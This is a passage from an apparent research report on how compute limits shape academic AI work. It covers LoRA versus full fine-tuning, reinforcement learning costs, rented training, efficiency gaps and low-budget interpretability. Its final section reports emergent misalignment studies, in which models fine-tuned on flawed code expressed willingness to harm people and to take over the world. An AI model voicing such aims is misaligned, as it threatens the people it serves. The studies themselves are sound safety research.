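In return, the LoRA models retained more of their earlier abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5 percent on three tests of common sense and basic science, while the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7 percent. After training on maths, the two methods showed about the same loss.

In 2025, Thinking Machines, the AI company Mira Murati founded, tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. It varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and searched for the best learning rate each time. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning if every layer had an adapter. Adapters mattered most on the layers that hold most of the parameters. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times higher, so comparing the two methods at the same rate puts one of them at a disadvantage. Large batches also hurt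 LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank.

The company explains LoRA's limits by how much information an adapter can store. Memorising a training text takes at most about one bit per token, and experiments suggest a network can hold about two bits per parameter. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 48 million parameters, so it could store 96 million bits, roughly enough for 100 million tokens. A rank-256 adapter could store 1.4 billion bits, far less than the 20 billion that continued pre-training might require.

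This estimate is rough. By the same calculation, the rank-16 adapter that Biderman and colleagues trained on 73 million tokens of programming questions had about enough capacity for its training data, yet it scored far below full fine-tuning. Limited capacity is even less able to explain the results of a 2026 paper on multi-step procedures such as handling an insurance claim. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on only 2,700 example conversations. The rank-128 version scored less than half as high on task completion as the fully fine-tuned one (2.10 against 4.47), and raising the rank from 32 to 128 barely helped.

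Other recent results favour LoRA. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8 percent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics exam, using about a third of the GPU memory. The gap is less than one problem, so the exam could hardly have detected a real difference. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared plain LoRA with several newer variants on a one-billion-parameter model. Once each method had a well-chosen learning rate, the variants stayed within about two points of plain LoRA at every rank, which suggests that tuning the learning rate carefully helps more than switching to a newer variant.

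LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures. A lab that only needs a working model can ignore this. A lab that studies how fine-tuning changes a model cannot assume that a LoRA result also holds for full fine-tuning, and would do well to check by fully fine-tuning a smaller model.

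### Reinforcement learning costs more

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates that average with a second network, which takes up additional memory.

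Memory-saving methods seem to work well for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems, even at rank 1. Its explanation is that a score marking an answer only right or wrong carries at most about one bit, however long the answer is. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, so the scores supplied at most about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter had about 3 million parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, also describes LoRA as surprisingly competitive in reinforcement learning.

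*Structure Over Scale* (2026) warns that these results depend on the training settings. With one fixed GRPO set-up, training collapsed at high LoRA ranks, even with larger batches. The paper attributes this to the combination of batch size, number of updates and learning-rate schedule. A small group may therefore need several attempts before a run works, and each attempt is expensive in reinforcement learning.

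Reinforcement learning gives the model little information per token, which is why a rank-1 LoRA is enough and also why the training is expensive. Supervised training gives the model up to about one bit per token, while reinforcement learning gives it one bit per answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. The model also has to generate those tokens before it can learn from them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from about 5.3 million answers.

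Small research groups therefore scale GRPO down. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) used one A40 with 48 gigabytes of memory. Full fine-tuning did not fit, so the study used LoRA. It also cut each group to eight answers, far fewer than in earlier work. Smaller groups fit in memory but make the average that GRPO relies on noisier.

*TUDUM* (2026) shows what a somewhat larger budget allows. To build a model that reasons in Turkish, the developers first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with rank-64 LoRA on four H200s, making five passes over the data. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the right format, reasoning in Turkish and reasonable length. They warn that too strong a reward for Turkish could compete with getting the answer right.

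### Renting the training

A research group can also pay a company to do the training on the company's GPUs. Few universities have much hardware of their own. Yuan and colleagues cite a survey of 167 American universities in which only two averaged more than one H100 GPU per student.

Thinking Machines runs such a service, called Tinker. Researchers write the training program and choose the data, the rewards, and settings such as the learning rate and LoRA rank, while Tinker performs the forward and backward passes and generates answers. It offers only LoRA, so anyone who wants to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning has to run the full fine-tuning elsewhere. The company's findings in favour of LoRA also support its own product, although it publishes their limits too.

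Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate prices per million tokens for generating text and for training on it. The table applies the November 2026 prices to supervised fine-tuning on 100 million tokens and to reinforcement learning with 320,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the same number of answers as in the Thinking Machines experiment.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
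|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | $44 | $330 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion (5 billion) | $74 | $500 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | $410 | $3,100 |
| Inkling | 975 billion (41 billion) | $560 | $3,300 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $3,200 | $18,200 |

At these prices, supervised fine-tuning of a small model fits almost any budget, and a student can train models that no university lab could fit on its own machines. Reinforcement learning soon becomes expensive. A run with as many answers as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, at 4,000 tokens each, would cost about $22,000 for Qwen3-8B and $219,000 for Inkling. These are the costs of single runs that work the first time.

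The cloud-computing company Beam (2026) reported that Tinker would raise its generation prices by about half and its training prices by about a tenth on 17 July 2026. Reinforcement learning costs would rise most because the method generates so much text.

Grants cover some of the cost. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Tinker Research and Teaching Grants* offers research credits starting at $5,000, and $250 per student for university courses. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from August 2026, adds grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models. At November's prices, $5,000 would pay for about 15 of the table's reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-8B, and $50,000 would pay for about 15 on Inkling.

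Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), unused credits expire after 12 months, and the company pays no university overhead. Researchers own their work but need the company's written approval before they publish anything that uses its materials or refers to it. Someone who used a grant to look for safety problems in Inkling, the company's own model, would therefore need its permission to publish them, while a researcher who downloaded Inkling and fine-tuned it on other hardware would not.

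### When a provider withdraws a model

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to the public in stages. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026 and cut off customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. A user in the company's forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted in May that the choice of models was already limited to versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning.

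Researchers can use a fine-tuned OpenAI model only until the company retires its base model, which will happen on 14 January 2027 for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI does not release their parameters, so after that date nobody outside the company will be able to repeat experiments that depended on the models.

Hosting services withdraw open-weight models too, but the parameters remain available. In October 2026 Google Cloud stopped hosting several open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2 Thinking, and told users to deploy them themselves. Doubleword shut down Inkling on 30 October, three and a half months after its release.

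Running Inkling yourself is an alternative only if you have the hardware. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 490 gigabytes. That would not fit on the four GPUs a typical academic can use, but it would fit on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte cards.

Tinker also retires models, and on 12 June 2026 it dropped every Llama model. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* recommends a Qwen model to replace each one and advises users not to depend on any particular model. That is reasonable advice for a business, but replacing the model partway through a study changes the experiment.

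In one experiment with reinforcement learning on maths, the company chose Llama-3.1-8B over Qwen because Qwen's pre-training data included material that improves maths performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Tinker's recommended replacement for that Llama model is Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

### What the researcher inherits

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it cannot show how the model would have turned out if its developer had built it differently. A researcher can add text to what the model has seen but can't remove any. To find out whether a skill came from a particular dataset, someone has to pre-train two models that differ only in that dataset. Testing the effect of the order in which a model saw its training texts also requires pre-training models that differ only in that order.

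The architecture (the arrangement and size of the layers) and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, are also largely fixed. The parameters were trained for one layout and one vocabulary, and most of them would be useless with a different one.

LoRA can't train a model from scratch. Wang and colleagues explain that a model starting from random weights has to change in far more directions than a low-rank correction allows.

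A fine-tuned model may also inherit choices made by a second developer. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An unexpected behaviour in a fine-tuned Inkling could therefore come from the researcher's data, Thinking Machines' training or Kimi, and the researcher cannot always tell which from fine-tuning alone.

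### Where the open models come from

Tinker's price list gives a rough picture of who supplies the open-weight models that researchers build on. In November 2026 it had 23 models, not counting those due for retirement in October, and most had been released that year. Fourteen came from four Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The other nine came from three American companies: Nvidia, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker. None came from a university. The list is one company's selection and includes its own models, so it is not a complete count.

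Base models have not been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Thinking Machines recommends them for research on the later stages of training, because the developer has not yet shaped their behaviour. Its list includes only two, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

Inkling, released in July 2026, added an American alternative among the largest models. The software developer Simon Willison judged it competitive with the open models from China. Thinking Machines says it is a good starting point for customisation but not the strongest model available.

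All of these suppliers can stop releasing new models, but they can't take back those people have already downloaded. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines commits to "the most open option the evidence supports". Under that commitment, it might keep a future model's parameters private if safety tests went badly.

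## Do efficiency gains narrow the gap, or do large labs gain as much?

Companies can use nearly all of the methods described so far, and some of those methods came from company labs in the first place. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what happens when training becomes cheaper for everyone at once. It links a trained model's performance p to the money i that its developer spent on compute:

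p = f(i)

Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as loss, the prediction error that training reduces. The function f combines the number of operations a dollar buys with the performance an algorithm gets from those operations, so better chips and better algorithms both raise f.

When efficiency rises, any given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Any given budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they keep their lead, and new abilities appear in their models first and reach academics and individuals last.

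### A group with $10,000 and a lab with $100 million

Suppose that a university group spends $10,000 on a training run and a company lab spends $100 million. Effective compute is the compute that a budget buys, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithm uses it. If every tenfold rise in effective compute adds one equal step of performance, then

p = log₁₀(E × i)

where E is efficiency and starts at 1. The group is at step 4 and the lab at step 8. A new method that makes training ten times cheaper raises E to 10, which moves the group to step 5 and the lab to step 9. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets. E cancels out, so the gap stays at four steps however large the saving.

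The group has still gained something, because it can now train and study models that used to cost $100,000.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that spending stays constant and that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, then drop both assumptions. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, up to about 22 times as much. The table shows how an increase in spending like this, and other changes, would affect the example.

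| Change | Group | Lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Both save tenfold | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Both save tenfold, and the lab spends 22 times as much | 5 | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| Only the lab saves tenfold | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Both save tenfold, but performance can't rise above step 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

A tenfold saving is plausible. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well after 2.8 million GPU-hours of training as the Llama model did after 30.8 million. But even at $1.70 an hour, the lowest recent price for an H100, 2.8 million GPU-hours would cost about $4.7 million, 470 times the group's budget.

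The equal steps are a simplification, because a language model's loss roughly follows a power law. Each tenfold rise in compute removes the same fraction of the removable error, meaning the error that more compute could still remove. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found an exponent of 0.093 in experiments on small models, so each tenfold rise removes about 19 percent. If the group's removable error is 1.00, the lab's is 0.42. After a tenfold saving for both, these fall to 0.81 and 0.34, and the difference shrinks from 0.58 to 0.46.

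So the gap narrows a little when measured by loss, but it may not narrow in what the models can do. Pilz and colleagues point out that abilities can appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly.

### Memory is a special case

The formula treats compute as something people can buy in any amount, but a researcher with one GPU can't train a model that doesn't fit in its memory. A company can add GPUs and shard the model across them. A method that makes the model fit therefore lets the researcher train a model that previously only the company could train.

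Companies have memory to spare because they need so many GPUs for speed. At 16 bytes per parameter, training Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, would take 15.6 terabytes of memory, or about 195 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Completing Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would take roughly 536,000 A100s, which together have about 2,750 times as much memory. Activations and duplicate copies of the model would use a good part of that memory. Companies still benefit from saving memory, because fitting each copy onto fewer GPUs reduces the data the GPUs have to exchange, but the savings are unlikely to determine whether they can train a model at all.

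This is the best argument that memory savings favour small groups, but the advantage comes only once, when the model first fits. After that, training time is the limit, and pre-training a 14-billion-parameter model on a gaming card would still take about 26 years. Saving more memory would make room for a larger model, which would take even longer to train. The speedup from larger batches also goes to people with at least two GPUs.

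Some of the most effective company methods, such as the mixture of experts, save arithmetic by using more memory. Inkling uses only 41 billion of its parameters per token, so it needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of that size but 24 times the memory. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that this design speeds up training roughly sevenfold and expect the greatest benefits in runs above 10²³ FLOP. They note that it depends on large amounts of memory and fast links between machines.

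That trade suits a company with more memory than it needs, but not someone with a single GPU. Offloading reduces the disadvantage, as MegaTrain's 120-billion-parameter test showed, but only with a great deal of host memory.

### Gains that grow with scale

In the example, a new algorithm helps both spenders by the same factor. Some algorithms, called scale-dependent, help large runs more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a very large one. With those numbers, the $10,000 group would gain 0.04 of a step and the lab 0.6, so the gap would widen from 4 steps to about 4.6 even if the method were published and anyone could use it.

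Researchers disagree about how much of the progress in AI has been of this kind. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with a negligible part of the gain coming from better scaling. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Even after adding other studies' estimates for the innovations they couldn't test, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

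They argue that the missing gains exist only at large scale. They tested this by training Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all innovations. The move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, both of which depend on scale, accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

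Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from algorithms than those with small budgets. However, their largest model had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, and they say it is sensitive to the exponent they measured for LSTMs. Both scale-dependent changes are also old and public, and university groups now use them routinely. The newer Transformer changes they tested helped by about the same factor at every size.

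The choice between Adam and SGD did too. This is mildly good news for memory-saving optimizers, since it suggests that an optimizer's effect on training efficiency doesn't depend much on the size of the run. But the comparison covered only two optimizers, neither a memory-saving one, and only very small models.

Sanderson and colleagues ran a similar test on two sizes of a small GPT-type model. Methods they expected to work at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Methods they expected to need large scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. These results match their prediction, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

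The most useful measurement for academics comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, and trained models using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a day on one A100. At that budget, six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and six years of better text gave a 12-fold gain. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold. This is the access effect at a scale within reach of many academics, and it came from recipes and text that anyone could download.

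Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and the scores were noisy. They suspect that selecting training text carefully matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. If so, better text selection is one kind of progress that helps small groups more than companies. They add that better model designs probably helped mainly by removing obstacles to using more compute, such as unstable training or a lack of memory and bandwidth. Such designs mainly help groups that have more compute to use.

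Small groups can also invent methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half could have been developed on eight or fewer H100s. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required has doubled every year. When a university publishes a new method, companies can immediately apply it to far larger runs, so the gap does not narrow.

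People who can't afford a large test can also miss the value of an idea whose benefits depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that looks modest or even harmful in a small experiment may be valuable in a large one.

### Gains that companies keep to themselves

OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that others now get companies' discoveries mainly through leaks or staff who change jobs, or by making the same discoveries independently. Some companies also design their own chips.

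Outsiders can't easily measure gains that companies don't publish. In a rare exception, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pre-training loss on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki offered the record as a first step towards shared safety limits, and acknowledged that it would show competitors where OpenAI stands. The loss is measured as log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training.

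Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity itself therefore fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. Under a power law, steady growth in compute should make the curve flatter over time, so something else must have changed.

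Private research is one possible explanation, but the record can't confirm it because it shows loss against date, not against compute used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would separate better methods from bigger runs. A pseudonymous forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and a much larger compute budget took effect almost together. On this account, the lab's efficiency gains arrived along with extra spending, and outsiders got neither.

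The acceleration may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, and adds that OpenAI calls the test sample small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, and notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 although the finished models improved a great deal. Pre-training loss does not reflect anything developers do to a model afterwards.

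Anthropic provides more direct evidence that companies hold back useful methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the confidential details could help rival companies move faster. It would be unlikely to do this if its methods were already common knowledge. On 4 December, Anthropic did publish its own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan wrote in the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that labs rarely share such data.

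### When the gap does close

If performance has a ceiling, the leaders stop improving and the others catch up. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a company gains almost nothing by spending more on one. In the last row of the table, each further tenfold saving would move the group up one step and leave the lab where it is, so the two would be level after four savings. A ceiling can also be practical. For example, a voice control system may only need to recognise a fixed list of commands. General language models show no sign of a ceiling yet, since the loss of OpenAI's models is still falling.

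The gap also stops mattering when a research question needs only a fixed level of model capability. For example, a group studying how the order of training texts affects what a model learns may be able to use a model that was impressive five years ago. Only the access effect matters for such work, so any efficiency gain helps.

The wait can be long, however. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that algorithms improve about 2.8-fold a year, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together these give a fourfold gain each year, or 0.6 of a step. At that rate, the group would need more than six and a half years to reach the lab's starting point. With the slower gains that Patel and Han measured at small scale, it would need more than nine. Both figures assume that GPUs keep getting cheaper, and the 2026 rental market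 gives reason to doubt that.

Better fine-tuning can shorten the wait, because it makes a model more capable without a better pre-training run. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of general ability rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. The estimate is uncertain (35 to 75 percent), and some of the improvement probably came from reinforcement learning runs that a small group couldn't afford.

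### Why cheaper hardware and cloud credits may not be enough

*Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the concentration of compute shapes which questions researchers ask, which results others can reproduce and who sets the research agenda. It describes the common expectation that cheaper hardware or occasional cloud credits will solve the problem as incomplete.

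The two-spender example gives one reason to agree. Cheaper hardware lowers costs for both the lab and the group. Only the group gets credits, and $90,000 of them would move it up a full step until they ran out. The lab would restore the gap by raising its spending tenfold, and OpenAI raised its spending by more than that in the three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The paper proposes that conferences, funders and developers change their norms. Conferences would add benchmark tracks for low-compute work and require authors to compare their methods with lightweight baselines. Authors would report compute and energy in a standard form. These changes would not give researchers more hardware, but they would lead reviewers to give more weight to small experiments when deciding what to publish. Standard reporting would also help fill a gap in the evidence, since authors rarely disclose their hardware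 now.

*Resource Democratization*, an earlier survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found them more worried about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between academia and industry. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 57 percent said that a lack of compute had stopped an important experiment in the past year. These findings can both be true, because a researcher may lose an experiment to a lack of GPUs and still find it harder to hire good people. A survey of worries also misses the projects that people never considered because they were out of reach. Still, if talent and data are the larger obstacles, there is more reason to expect little from credits alone.

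Low-compute tracks would favour methods that work well in small experiments, but some of those fail at scale, and a method that needs scale, like mixture of experts, might never win there. The reporting rules would apply only to people who submit papers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish how much compute they used for their newest models.

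## What can be learned about AI models with a few GPUs?

Much research on AI models is about how they work or why they misbehave, and a small or old model is often enough for that. A researcher with a few GPUs can train small models from scratch under controlled conditions, examine the inner workings of a model that someone else has released, or fine-tune such a model until it misbehaves and then look for the cause.

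### Training small models from scratch

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced language models built for research rather than for use, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate passages. All the models that shared a dataset were trained on the same text in the same order, and the team saved 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers can therefore compare models that differ only in size, and can look up exactly which texts a model had been trained on at any point.

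One set of eight models took 136,070 GPU-hours on A100s. The team trained two sets and then retrained both with better settings, for a total of 544,280 GPU-hours. That would take more than 15 years on four A100s, and the company Stability AI provided the computing. But the 12-billion-parameter model used more than half the hours in each set, and academics can train the smaller models. The last column of the table gives estimates from Khandelwal and colleagues for a lab with four A100s and the best settings.

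| Parameters | GPU-hours in the original project | Days on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1,030 | 3 |
| 410 million | 2,540 | 12 |
| 1 billion | 4,830 | 18 |
| 2.8 billion | 14,240 | 71 |
| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | 170 |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | not tested |

The saved checkpoints let researchers run some experiments with much less computing time than a full run. To test how training text affects gender bias, Biderman and colleagues took checkpoints of four model sizes from 7 percent before the end of training, changed the masculine pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and trained to the end again. On a test of whether models link occupations with the stereotypical gender, the retrained models gave fewer stereotypical answers at every size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model changed from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. For that model, repeating 7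 percent of the run would take about 12 days on four A100s, compared with 170 for the full run. This works only for text that comes late in training, since changing the early text means starting again.

Several researchers expected models to memorise texts seen late in training more often, because a model has less time to absorb them into its general knowledge. Pythia tested this by giving each model the first 32 tokens of its training passages and checking whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread evenly over the training run, so a developer can't protect sensitive text by placing it early or late. This kind of test needs no training but still takes a lot of compute. Pythia estimates that trying all reasonable passage lengths would take about as much compute as retraining every model.

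The re-examination of CLIP, which Khandelwal and colleagues gave as an example of what academic labs ought to be doing, was a larger project. CLIP learns by matching each image in a batch with its own caption, using what is called a contrastive loss. CLIP's developers had compared this with the simpler approach of training a model to write the caption, and had found that captioning improved much more slowly with more data. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar et al., 2023) repeated the comparison, using the same images and amount of compute for both methods and models of about the same size.

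They then froze the part of each model that processes images and tested how useful it was for other tasks. In the smaller pair of models, plain captioning reached 80.2 percent on ImageNet, against 81.4 percent for contrastive training. A variant that predicted all the words of a caption at once for most of the images reached 81.3 percent. On questions about text that appears in images, both captioning models scored 62.2 and the contrastive one scored 56.5. Contrastive training was still better at classifying images without labelled examples, though its lead shrank as the models grew. The contrastive loss had therefore received too much credit for CLIP's success, but it has some advantages.

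Tschannen and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and trained their models on up to 9 billion examples. Each smaller model needed about 450 hours on one of Google's TPU v4 chips per billion examples. At 9 billion, training a pair of them would occupy four chips for nearly three months, and a larger pair would take about ten months. The paper also covers several variants and batch sizes. A university lab could have run a reduced version of this comparison, but it would have struggled to show that the result held as the models grew, which was the point in dispute.

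### Looking inside released models

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations. A single activation value usually has no clear meaning. Many researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the two steps are

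f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where x holds the model's activations for one token and f the strength of each dictionary entry. The function σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The second step rebuilds the activations from the entries that remain. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few entries. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will then correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone of voice.

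An autoencoder has only one hidden layer, so training one takes little compute if the model it is used to explain is small. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 autoencoders for each of three models on two 80-gigabyte-class A800 GPUs, with about 500 million tokens per autoencoder.

| Model | Parameters | Hours for 30 autoencoders | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
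| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 17 | 20 GB |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3 billion | 37 | 30 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 60 | 70 GB |

The smallest of these jobs would fit on a gaming card. The compute required grows with the size of the model, because the GPU has to run it to produce the activations, and with the number of layers the researcher wants to cover. *ScopeSAE* (2026) avoids the second increase by training one autoencoder that chooses among nine layers as it goes, which took 7.9 hours on one A800 for a model with a billion parameters.

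Covering a whole model takes much more compute. Lieberum and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trained more than 400 autoencoders on every layer and sublayer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each. This took over 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3's compute cost $4.6 million, so at the same rate the autoencoders would have cost more than $900,000. The team stored the activations on disk because recreating them each time would have cost more, and the files took up about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes). For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they covered only three layers.

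Google released its autoencoders for Gemma, and others now build on them with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used the autoencoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to study whether a model works towards a later word while it writes earlier ones. The whole project took 250 GPU-hours on a machine with four A40s, or under three days if all four were busy.

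Almost all of that time, 240 hours, went into changing features and observing the effect on the model's output. Testing often costs more than training in this field. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training 16 autoencoders took about 84 hours on an H100, while scoring them repeatedly during training took 500 to 650 hours. At October's average rental price of $2.74 an hour, the training would cost about $230 and the scoring $1,400 to $1,800.

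### Making a model misbehave in order to study it

Some of the most productive low-budget work concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen made for coding. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code or presented the flawed code as teaching material.

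This kind of fine-tuning is very cheap. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* using rank-32 LoRA on 5,400 examples, which takes 43 training steps. At Tinker's November 2026 prices, one run would cost about $2.40 for Qwen3-8B and $30 for Inkling if each example had 1,000 tokens.

Memory-saving methods are routine in these studies. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covered six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using LoRA, an 8-bit optimizer and two texts in memory at a time. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) stored its models at 4-bit precision so that each fit on a single A100 with its autoencoder. With this setup, testing one feature at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three to five hours on a model with 27 billion. Searching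 a million documents for text that activates the features took up to eight days.

Turner and colleagues went further and produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest change LoRA can make. A rank-1 adapter can push a model's activations in only one direction, so it is much easier to study than a full set of changed parameters. They reported that the adapter's direction changed sharply during training, just as the model became misaligned.

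Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B, a model that takes about 10 gigabytes in 4-bit form. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, then seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. The sharp turn in the adapter also did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

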